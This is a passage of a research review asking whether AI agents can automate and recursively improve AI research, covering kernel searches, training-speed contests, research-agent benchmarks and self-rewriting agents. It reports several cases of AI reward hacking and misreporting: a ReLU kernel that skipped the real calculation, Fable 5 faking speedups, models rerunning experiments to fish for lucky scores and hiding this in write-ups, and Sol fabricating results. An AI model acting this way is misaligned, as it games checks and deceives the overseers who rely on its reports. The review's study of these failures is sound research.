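Accuracy after one epoch may also be a poor guide to final accuracy. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a similar 22-cycle experiment in which three language models wrote edits to existing designs instead of complete programs. Adhikari and colleagues trained some of the best designs for 50 epochs and compared their rankings after one epoch and after 50. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.93 for one language model's designs and 0.64 for another's. For the third it was 0.50, but there were too few designs to rule out chance. A loop could therefore keep improving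 its one-epoch scores after the fully trained networks had stopped getting better.

### Plateaus without recursion

Most of these searches improved quickly and then leveled off, at least until people widened the search space. ASI-Arch had not clearly leveled off when it stopped, but its gains were small. None of the searches showed the steady deterioration seen in models trained on their own unchecked text.

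A plateau in a narrow search space has a different cause from model collapse. The search has already found most of the good designs in the space, and the best one does not get worse. Adding human-written data would not help, but allowing new kinds of design might. Weak transfer also differs from collapse, because a design can perform poorly on its first trial on a new task, whereas collapse builds up over generations of training.

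NAS provides much less evidence about whether improvements would compound, because researchers rarely used the products of one search to run the next. AmoebaNet-A, for example, classifies photographs, which doesn't help a search choose mutations. ASI-Arch relied on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and its discoveries did not improve those models. Zoph and Le could have used their result to upgrade their search, since their controller was an LSTM and the search had found a component that outperformed the LSTM, but they kept the LSTM controller in their reported experiments. A better controller might have made little difference anyway, because most of the computing time went into training the candidates.

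The loop that Khalid and colleagues built is an exception. They trained the model on the successful designs from each round before it proposed the next, and this improved its designs for most of the run. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, and the gains leveled off after about 18 cycles.

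## Evidence from kernel optimization and training-speed records

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Training a large model runs the same kernels over and over, so a faster kernel makes the whole run cheaper. Kernel optimization is probably the easiest part of AI research to automate. An agent can test a new kernel by comparing its output with that of a trusted program and timing it, without relying on a language model's judgment. Both checks usually take seconds or minutes, whereas neural architecture search has to train each candidate before scoring it. However, a faster kernel still does the same calculation, which limits how much it can help.

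### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a coding agent that Google DeepMind used to speed up the training of its own Gemini models. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It samples a parent program from an archive of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
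2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It adds the new program and its score to the archive, from which later rounds draw their parents.

Scoring can start with small tests, so that faulty programs drop out before they use much compute. The archive keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of drawing on the archive, results were worse on both problems they tried. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model, so a better model makes this kind of search more productive.

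For Gemini, Novikov and colleagues chose a kernel that multiplies large matrices. The kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size, timing each version on Google's TPU chips. A bad rule could slow the kernel but couldn't make its answers wrong, because the rule only decides how to divide the work. The researchers used half of the matrix shapes for the search and saved the other half to test the result.

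With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule human experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say such work had previously taken engineers several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it had taken weeks.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design its next TPU chips and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update is a collection of successes and gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

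### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law explains why a 23 percent gain shrank to 1 percent. If an operation takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − p) + p/s

Here s is 1.23 and the new total is 0.99, so p is about 0.05. The kernel therefore took roughly 5 percent of training time, though the true share could be between 3 and 8 percent because the 1 percent figure is rounded. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that share.

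Each further speedup of the same kernel also saves less time. Suppose training takes 100 days and the kernel accounts for 5.3 of them. Making it 23 percent faster saves 1 day the first time, 0.8 days the second time and 0.7 days the third.

Speedups to different operations add up. If a system made every operation 23 percent faster, the whole training run would be 23 percent faster, so a search that covers many kernels can matter much more than one that perfects a single kernel. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32 percent in a model Google runs for users.

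Gemini helped cut its own training time by 1 percent, but this does not make it 1 percent better at writing kernels. Google could use the saved time to train the next model slightly longer, but the effect on that model's searches for faster kernels would probably be too small to notice.

### False speedups

*KernelBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write fast kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, a model tries to write a faster replacement for code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. In early 2025, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks on average.

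In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the usual test overstated how well the best models performed against PyTorch. They gave seven models five attempts at each task and counted the fastest correct kernel. Kernels from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed by the usual method, but only 0.88 times after two corrections.

One correction changed PyTorch's settings. Recent NVIDIA chips have a faster, slightly less precise mode for multiplying matrices, which programmers can turn on with one line of code. The original test left it off, so a model could seem to beat PyTorch just by turning it on. For tasks that chain several operations together, this correction alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88.

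The other correction was to the test inputs, which had all been numbers between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, an operation that changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged, and it passed with a measured speedup of 374 times. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues caught such cases by also testing negative, larger and much smaller numbers.

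The corrected average understates how useful the models are. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of the tasks, and a developer could use its kernels for those tasks and PyTorch for the rest. The models also could not run and revise their kernels during the test, whereas AlphaEvolve does this thousands of times.

But revision doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator is faulty. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels and improved them over many rounds. The company had to correct its claimed speedups after flaws were discovered in the evaluation. One flaw let a kernel skip the calculation and return the right answer from memory that the trusted program had just used. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a stricter benchmark,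 on which Sakana's newer system still beat PyTorch for some practical operations.

Other researchers reused the original system's archive of about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel cheated or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. The bad kernels in the archive had not made the good ones worse, whereas a model that trains on a mixture of right and wrong answers learns from both.

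### Searches that beat human experts

Other kernels have held up under expert review. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) worked on TriMul, an operation in the AlphaFold models, which predict protein shapes. Human programmers had already competed publicly to write the fastest version.

TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, combines automated research with data recursion. In each round, an open model from OpenAI wrote 512 kernels, a program timed them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model. Fifty rounds produced 25,600 kernels and cost about $500. Reinforcement learning is normally used to raise the average score, but here only the best kernel mattered, so the researchers gave the fastest kernels extra weight in training and often had the model start from a good earlier kernel.

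| TriMul kernel | Time on an H100 chip (microseconds) | Time on an A100 chip (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 | 4,531 |
| Best of 25,600 from the untrained model | 5,390 | 9,220 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,161 | 2,198 |

The "untrained" model is the original one, without the extra training on TriMul. It made as many attempts, but its best kernel took about four times as long as the best human entry on the H100. The improvement came from learning from timed attempts and building on earlier kernels. The gain on the A100 is more surprising, since the search timed kernels only on H100s.

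The competition's organizers wrote that the strategy was similar to the best human solutions, "but executed on better". They also warned that storing some numbers at lower precision could cause errors in full-scale use. TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry on a second problem, an operation from DeepSeek's language models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the model for one problem at a time and did not aim to make it better at writing kernels in general.

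*K-Search* (2026) soon reported 1,030 microseconds for TriMul on an H100, another 11 percent off the time, using a different search method.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger search at Amazon, with more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agents running at once. The agents worked on 235 problems from an NVIDIA benchmark, each based on operations in real AI models. In November 2026, their kernels ranked first on the three public leaderboards they had entered. Across the 209 problems on those leaderboards, the kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch code.

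Some of the best kernels came from designs that were initially slower than existing ones. For one problem, the agents had a kernel 9.7 times as fast as the baseline when they tried a new design that was only 1.5 times as fast. The next version reached 7.1. A third agent combined the new design with the best existing kernel and reached 14.0, and later versions eventually reached 27.4. About a third of the final kernels had an ancestor at least 10 percent slower than the best kernel at the time. Safdar and Saadeldin's image-classifier agent, described in the previous section, had to discard any change that did not immediately improve the score, so it could not develop a design that scored worse at first.

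Adding agents did not by itself speed up the search. Early on, agents waited for chips that were busy only about 13 percent of the time, because each agent reserved a chip while its code was still compiling. Fixes that moved compiling out of this reserved time increased the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold.

Qu and colleagues had a language model choose which kernels to build on, and compared it with a fixed formula in an earlier version of the system. The language model did better on 35 of 38 problems in equal time, but only because it got through 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, the two were about even. This is further evidence that a smarter model may speed up a search very little if the search is limited by how quickly measurements can be made.

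### Training-speed records

Contests for the fastest training run give agents more freedom, because they can change the calculation itself as long as the trained model reaches a fixed level of quality. In a simple case, Karpathy's autoresearch experiment, a coding agent tried 700 changes, testing each in a training run of about five minutes. It kept 20, each of which gave an improvement of roughly half a percent.

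Most of the changes were modest, such as new settings for the optimizer. A few only changed the random seed, and any gains from those were probably luck. But Karpathy had missed the useful changes when he tuned the code by hand, and their gains added up when he combined them.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

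METR sorted the records by who set them and how original the ideas were. Only four credited an AI agent, and all four also credited a person. Two of these brought gains of about 1 percent each. Muon, an optimizer that people invented during the contest, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. METR rated all four AI contributions as shallow or moderate in originality, but many recent human records were also shallow or moderate. Four cases are too few for a firm comparison, especially as nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came before them.

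METR then ran six agents on the contest itself, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimates very roughly that each 1 percent gain had taken people $2,500 worth of labor, so the agents were not yet cheaper than people, although METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of compute on experiments.

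The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of these two agents' ideas, and especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found. The maintainer would have rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was almost at the target. That saved time in the contest but might not help train a better model.

A similar contest uses CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from the previous section. The goal is to train a classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 chip, and the record was 1.98 seconds. In a 2026 test, researchers gave three models five runs each to beat it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed. Claude Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, a 7.6 percent improvement, mainly by training on shrunken photographs first and full-size ones later. This technique was common in contests with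 larger photographs, but no CIFAR-10 record had used it.

Most of Fable's apparent progress was false. Timings during its runs showed a 22 percent improvement, about three times the gain that remained after the researchers removed the false speedups and retimed its best solution 200 times. The comparison is rough because the two sets of timings were made with somewhat different methods.

Fable moved some data preparation to before the clock started, added an untimed 60-second pause to let the chip cool, and resubmitted equivalent code, hoping to get a faster machine. In its notes, it reserved the word "genuine" for changes to the training method or kernels. It often used these tricks after it had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to keep going. A loop that must keep raising its score may start finding false improvements when it runs out of real ones.

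### Hardware limits and narrow targets

These gains accumulate, and false ones can be removed. Agents in the Amazon search had written kernels that timed several versions of themselves on first use and picked the fastest. Qu and colleagues banned this as a reward hack. Removing it from one of the best kernels reduced its speed by 6 percent, and the search soon recovered all of the lost speed. But NVIDIA rejected 14.5 percent of agent submissions as reward hacks in its own tests of the benchmark, and the final Amazon kernels had a median length of about 7,000 lines. Agents write this code faster than people can read it, so people have to rely on automated checks.

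The gains also come early. In the Amazon search, the first 2 percent of candidates brought 81 percent of the total improvement in score. This exaggerates the slowdown somewhat because of how the benchmark calculates scores. If b is the baseline's time, t the new kernel's time and m the shortest time the hardware allows, the score is

(b − m) / ((t − m) + (b − m))

If b is 40 milliseconds and m is 1, halving the time from 40 to 20 milliseconds raises the score by 0.17, while halving it from 5 to 2.5 milliseconds raises it by only 0.06.

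However, hardware still imposes the limit m. NVIDIA estimates that perfect kernels would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the two leaderboards for ordinary operations, where the Amazon kernels averaged 4.0 and 3.6 times. On the third leaderboard, for low-precision calculations, the limit is about 38 times and the kernels averaged 9.2. This leaves room for a further speedup of at most about 2.5 to 4 times. New chips create more room for improvement, but each has its own limit.

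If a lab could make all of its training four times as fast, the effect would be similar to having four times as many chips, which would be valuable but happen only once. The real gain would be smaller, because large labs already use well-tuned kernels. Qu and colleagues expect a smaller gain even when they put their own kernels into complete systems for running models.

Training methods have no such known limit, since a better method can avoid calculations instead of speeding them up. The nanoGPT record became 31 times faster on the same type of chip, and the effort needed for each further 1 percent improvement stayed roughly level while the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. But people did most of that work, and tricks that work for a fixed target may not help larger models. The contest did produce a widely useful idea, the Muon optimizer, but none of the agents' contributions has had a comparable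 effect.

For progress to accelerate, better models would have to find more speedups, and those speedups would have to lead to better models. There is good evidence that better models find more speedups. GPT-5.5 found real improvements to nanoGPT where GPT-5 had found none, and Fable 5 broke a record that Opus 4.8 could not. The evidence that these speedups lead to better models is much weaker. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent improvement is the clearest measurement of an AI system speeding up the training of its own model family, and these tests don't show that speedups found by earlier agents contributed to the newer models' greater skill.

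## Evidence from agents that carry out research projects

In the kernel searches and speed contests, people chose the problem and decided how to score solutions. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing, design experiments to distinguish good ideas from bad ones, and judge when the evidence is strong enough to stop. In several evaluations since 2024, agents have had to do more of this work, and they have generally done worse the more of it they had to do.

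### Improving an existing method

Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR introduced RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with human experts. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Given two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts narrowly overtook them at eight hours, and at 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents, so the agents gained less from extra time.

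Another early benchmark, *EXP-Bench*, drew 461 research tasks from 51 published AI papers. Agents scored 20 to 35 percent on individual aspects of an experiment, such as its design, but only 0.5 percent of their experiments were complete and could run.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a harder goal, inventing a method that also works outside the setting where they developed it. Each of its 140 tasks lets an agent change one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer. The agent receives the full code of at least three strong human methods and can test its own version up to three times. The benchmark scores the final version in at least three settings and caps the model's size so that the agent can't win by enlarging it.

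On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. The best human methods averaged 42.6 across 12 research areas, less than 50 because different methods are strongest on different measures. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, up from 28.1 on its first tests. It outscored the human methods in some areas, including optimization and theory, where it scored 50.1 against their 41.3. The comparison is demanding because the human methods are among the best that a whole field has produced and the agent had only three tests.

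Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. More freedom to plan experiments did not help much either. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide a compute budget between trials on small models and more compute-intensive trials on larger ones, as human researchers do, but only GPT-5.4 improved.

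They also tried TTT-Discover, the method that produced the fast TriMul kernel. On both tasks, the scores held steady or rose in the settings available to the method and fell in a hidden one. A kernel's speed can be the whole goal, but a training method's score in one setting is only a sample of how well it works, so a search can overfit to that setting.

### Changing how a model learns

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that if recursive self-improvement is going to compound, it has to do so mostly through better algorithms, because faster kernels eventually reach the limits of the hardware, while a better training algorithm helps every later training run. They gave agents ten research codebases, each with a working algorithm, and four hours on one chip to improve it. They then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator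 that the agent could not use.

A submission that only matches the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. For a result x that beats the original, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − original) / (optimum − original)

In one task, an agent scored 0.41 for raising the share of instructions that a model followed from 42.4 to 62.2 percent.

Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores understate the systems' performance because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. On one, it would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. More worryingly, 124 attempts scored below the original algorithm, although many were only slightly below it. Nineteen of the 124 produced no usable model.

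Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. More than half changed only how the training ran, such as its length or settings. The 122 that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that did not. Stronger models made such changes more often, which explains some of the difference in scores. When Chi and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

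Some of the biggest gains came from replacing the problem with an easier one. One codebase used reinforcement learning to train a model on a board puzzle, and the model solved it 17 percent of the time. Several agents instead generated many boards, labeled each step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. The model then solved every puzzle. This was sensible, but it did not improve reinforcement learning, and it would not work on problems where nobody can compute the best move.

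### InnovationEval

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether a model can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from a test based on the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, covered earlier, a model uses error messages to act as its own teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper during training, and Epoch cut off their internet access.

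Each model had to develop a new technique for the later stage of training and beat a strong baseline. It had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyze the results, and continue until it succeeded or gave up. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs running for about 16 days.

Sol's method beat the baseline, and Fable 5's did not. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 percent. The time adjustment is fair because a lab could spend the same extra time training with the baseline. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already knew.

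Both models reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on programming problems in the original paper, so luck of this size would make a useless method appear to achieve a fifth of that improvement.

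In their transcripts, both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model made during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much of it was deliberate and how much was confusion.

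The write-ups also exaggerated the novelty of the work. They gave long explanations of mechanisms that had little effect and barely acknowledged the existing methods the models had drawn on. Epoch's researchers therefore had to check every result by hand. Finding out whether an idea is new takes more work, but some of this checking would be easy to automate. For example, rerunning the final method with new random seeds and averaging the scores removes the advantage of picking a lucky run.

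Before Epoch published the results, Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to invent the method, only to make it work:

- GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for the name.
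- Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. The change it presented as its main contribution added little to its score.

Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper in some attempts, but none of those matched the original result. So besides a shortage of ideas, the agents had trouble carrying out an idea that was known to work.

InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, SDPO. That is a demanding standard, because SDPO is a published success and many human projects of similar cost find nothing. Fable 5's result may also understate what the underlying model can do, because Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Still, a model that could automate AI research would need to make discoveries like SDPO fairly often, and neither model came close.

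### Questions without a score

Even InnovationEval gave agents a number to improve, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did not. The team took research questions from two unpublished papers and had an agent write its own paper on each. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

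One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data falls outside what a model for tabular data can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 worth of model use and additional money for GPUs.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

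The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

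The problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the rest of its time arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

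Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question with different software, instead spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Its paper had many of the same faults.

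Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Sol reported a negative result honestly. In InnovationEval, Sol had left its reruns out of its write-up. A numerical target may have encouraged the cheating there, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Other evidence suggests that Sol cheats unusually often when cheating can raise its score. METR (2026) evaluated Sol on software tasks before its release and found that the measurement depended heavily on how evaluators treated cheating. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, and OpenAI acknowledged instances of the model "fabricating research results".

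Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward weak negative findings. Some members of the core team had already said that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They disclose this and have released the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

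### Judging research

A research loop without a numerical score needs some other evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might fill this role, since their agents' reviewer kept rejecting two bad papers. But it reviewed no good papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Some AI reviewers are too lenient. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) introduces ResearchArena, the test mentioned earlier in which automated reviewers overrated papers when they could not see the underlying code and results. In ResearchArena, a single off-the-shelf agent thinks of an idea, plans and runs the experiments, and writes and revises the paper. The study concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated paper-reviewing tool, is not trustworthy by itself, and that compute did not limit the agents. The agents in the shadow evaluation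 used the same tool and gave too much weight to its recommendation to accept their early drafts.

The agents' own reviewer was stricter but still too generous. It mostly rated the papers as weak rejects, while the human experts rejected them outright. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that more accurate ratings might have led the agents to change their approach instead of making small revisions.

Deciding which projects to start is another kind of judgment, and the models tested in SoundnessBench were too optimistic about research proposals. If a lab has to choose the better of two proposals, then by the filtering rule, a judge that is right 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds of backing the better one by 1.5, and one that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies them by 4.

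### Where agents have beaten researchers

Agents have been more successful on some other problems with a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues review earlier work and list several cases in which agents did better than people, including a large automated search for faster ways to train a small language model.

In another case, closer to research on new methods, several agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision, and did better than humans in a limited comparison. So agents can have useful ideas of their own, at least when they can test many of them against a metric.

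The agents in InnovationEval also had a measure, so a measure is not enough by itself. The difference may be due to how much people had already tried. Many researchers have worked on improving reinforcement learning for language models, and the agents had to match one of their successes. Probably fewer have worked on training strong models with weak supervision, so good ideas there may have been easier to find.

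### Weak researchers and declining models

None of these studies could have detected model collapse, because each tested existing models on a fixed task and none used an agent's results to train the next agent. The studies show that current agents often choose poor ideas, struggle to carry out good ones, and sometimes misreport what they found. These are limits of current models. To show decline, a study would have to find that later models are worse because earlier models helped to build them.

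Comparisons between successive models mostly point the other way, even though AI now writes much of the code behind them:

- Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, which leaves almost no room for improvement.
- Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried in February to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on a broader set of the organization's work, including planning research projects.
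- In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 while speeding up a training script. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others had achieved in eight.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models would have a year earlier, but newer models' scores are hard to interpret because those models have probably read the answer.

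AI research agents may not have caused these improvements, since people still directed the work and labs also used more compute. How much the agents' remaining weaknesses would slow a takeoff depends on what AI development mostly consists of. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of it requires open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on well-defined measures. If most of it is steady improvement, agents could speed it up considerably even if they still could not write a good paper.

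## How repeated automated research can go wrong

Automated research would collapse in its own way if a system got worse at research as it built each round on the last. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, agents rewrite the code of agents, and each successful version becomes the starting point for further changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with a simple coding agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, and a second language model read that agent's results on a coding test and suggested a new feature. The agent then added the feature to its own code, but the language models never changed. If the new version could still edit code, the system stored it in the archive with its test score.

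The system favors agents that score well and have few offspring. If an agent solves a share a of the test tasks and has n working offspring, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has three offspring has a weight of 0.125. One that solves 40 percent and has none has a weight of 0.27, so the system picks the weaker agent about twice as often.

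After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, although that run had not included Polyglot tasks.

The gains transferred less reliably to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent. But the Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the original by only a little over one point with each of two Claude models.

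Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system. These scores are for the smaller sets of tasks that guided the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive of old versions, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. Only 32.5 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system. This was the closest the experiment came to collapse, and keeping old versions was enough to avoid it.

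### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied a similar method to an agent that does machine-learning research. In their system, Weco AI's AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on a fixed set of research tasks within a fixed budget. The inner agent sees a public score for each solution as it works. The system grades the inner agent's final solutions on private data and accepts a rewrite only if the average grade beats the best so far.

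Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. Higher scores are better on all four:

| Unseen benchmark | Starting agent | Best at step 47 | Best at step 85 | Engineers' agent |
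|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research codebases | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on every benchmark, so the search found real improvements. Most of them came early, since only the contest score clearly rose between steps 47 and 85, and the other changes were within the margin of error.

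Srikanth and colleagues found no sign that repeated rewriting had made the agents more prone to reward hacking. They had the agents write kernels, a task the search had not used, and timed each kernel by itself and then in the training of a real model. They counted a kernel as a hack if it seemed more than 2 percent faster by itself but lost over half of that speedup or crashed in training. The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' agent. With 38 cases, that fall amounts to nine kernels, and the measure also counts kernels written without cheating whose speedup happens not to carry over to training.

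### Whether better agents make better improvements

In the main AIDE² run, the engineers' agent proposed all of the rewrites, and the inner agent became better at research without being asked to improve itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested self-improvement separately, in what they call an ignition test. They started with the inner agent from step 47 and ran 50 more steps, with either that agent or the engineers' agent proposing the rewrites. They ran each version three times.

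The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the engineers' agent in about 40, but the runs varied too much to show that either was better. The self-improved agent had not become noticeably worse at improving agents, but there was no evidence that it would speed up the loop.

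In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents that had improved at coding also seemed better at improving agents. The SWE-bench score reached 50 percent when improved agents could make changes, but only 39 percent when the original agent made every change. Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, though, so this might not hold for other kinds of work.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested whether agents developed for some subjects could make improvements in another. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed the agents to predict conference decisions on papers and to train simulated robots. Each agent then had 50 attempts to build a better grader of Olympiad mathematics solutions, and the graders barely improved. The researchers repeated the test with a new system whose agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to make changes, and those agents produced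 much better graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the procedures they had learned, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts.

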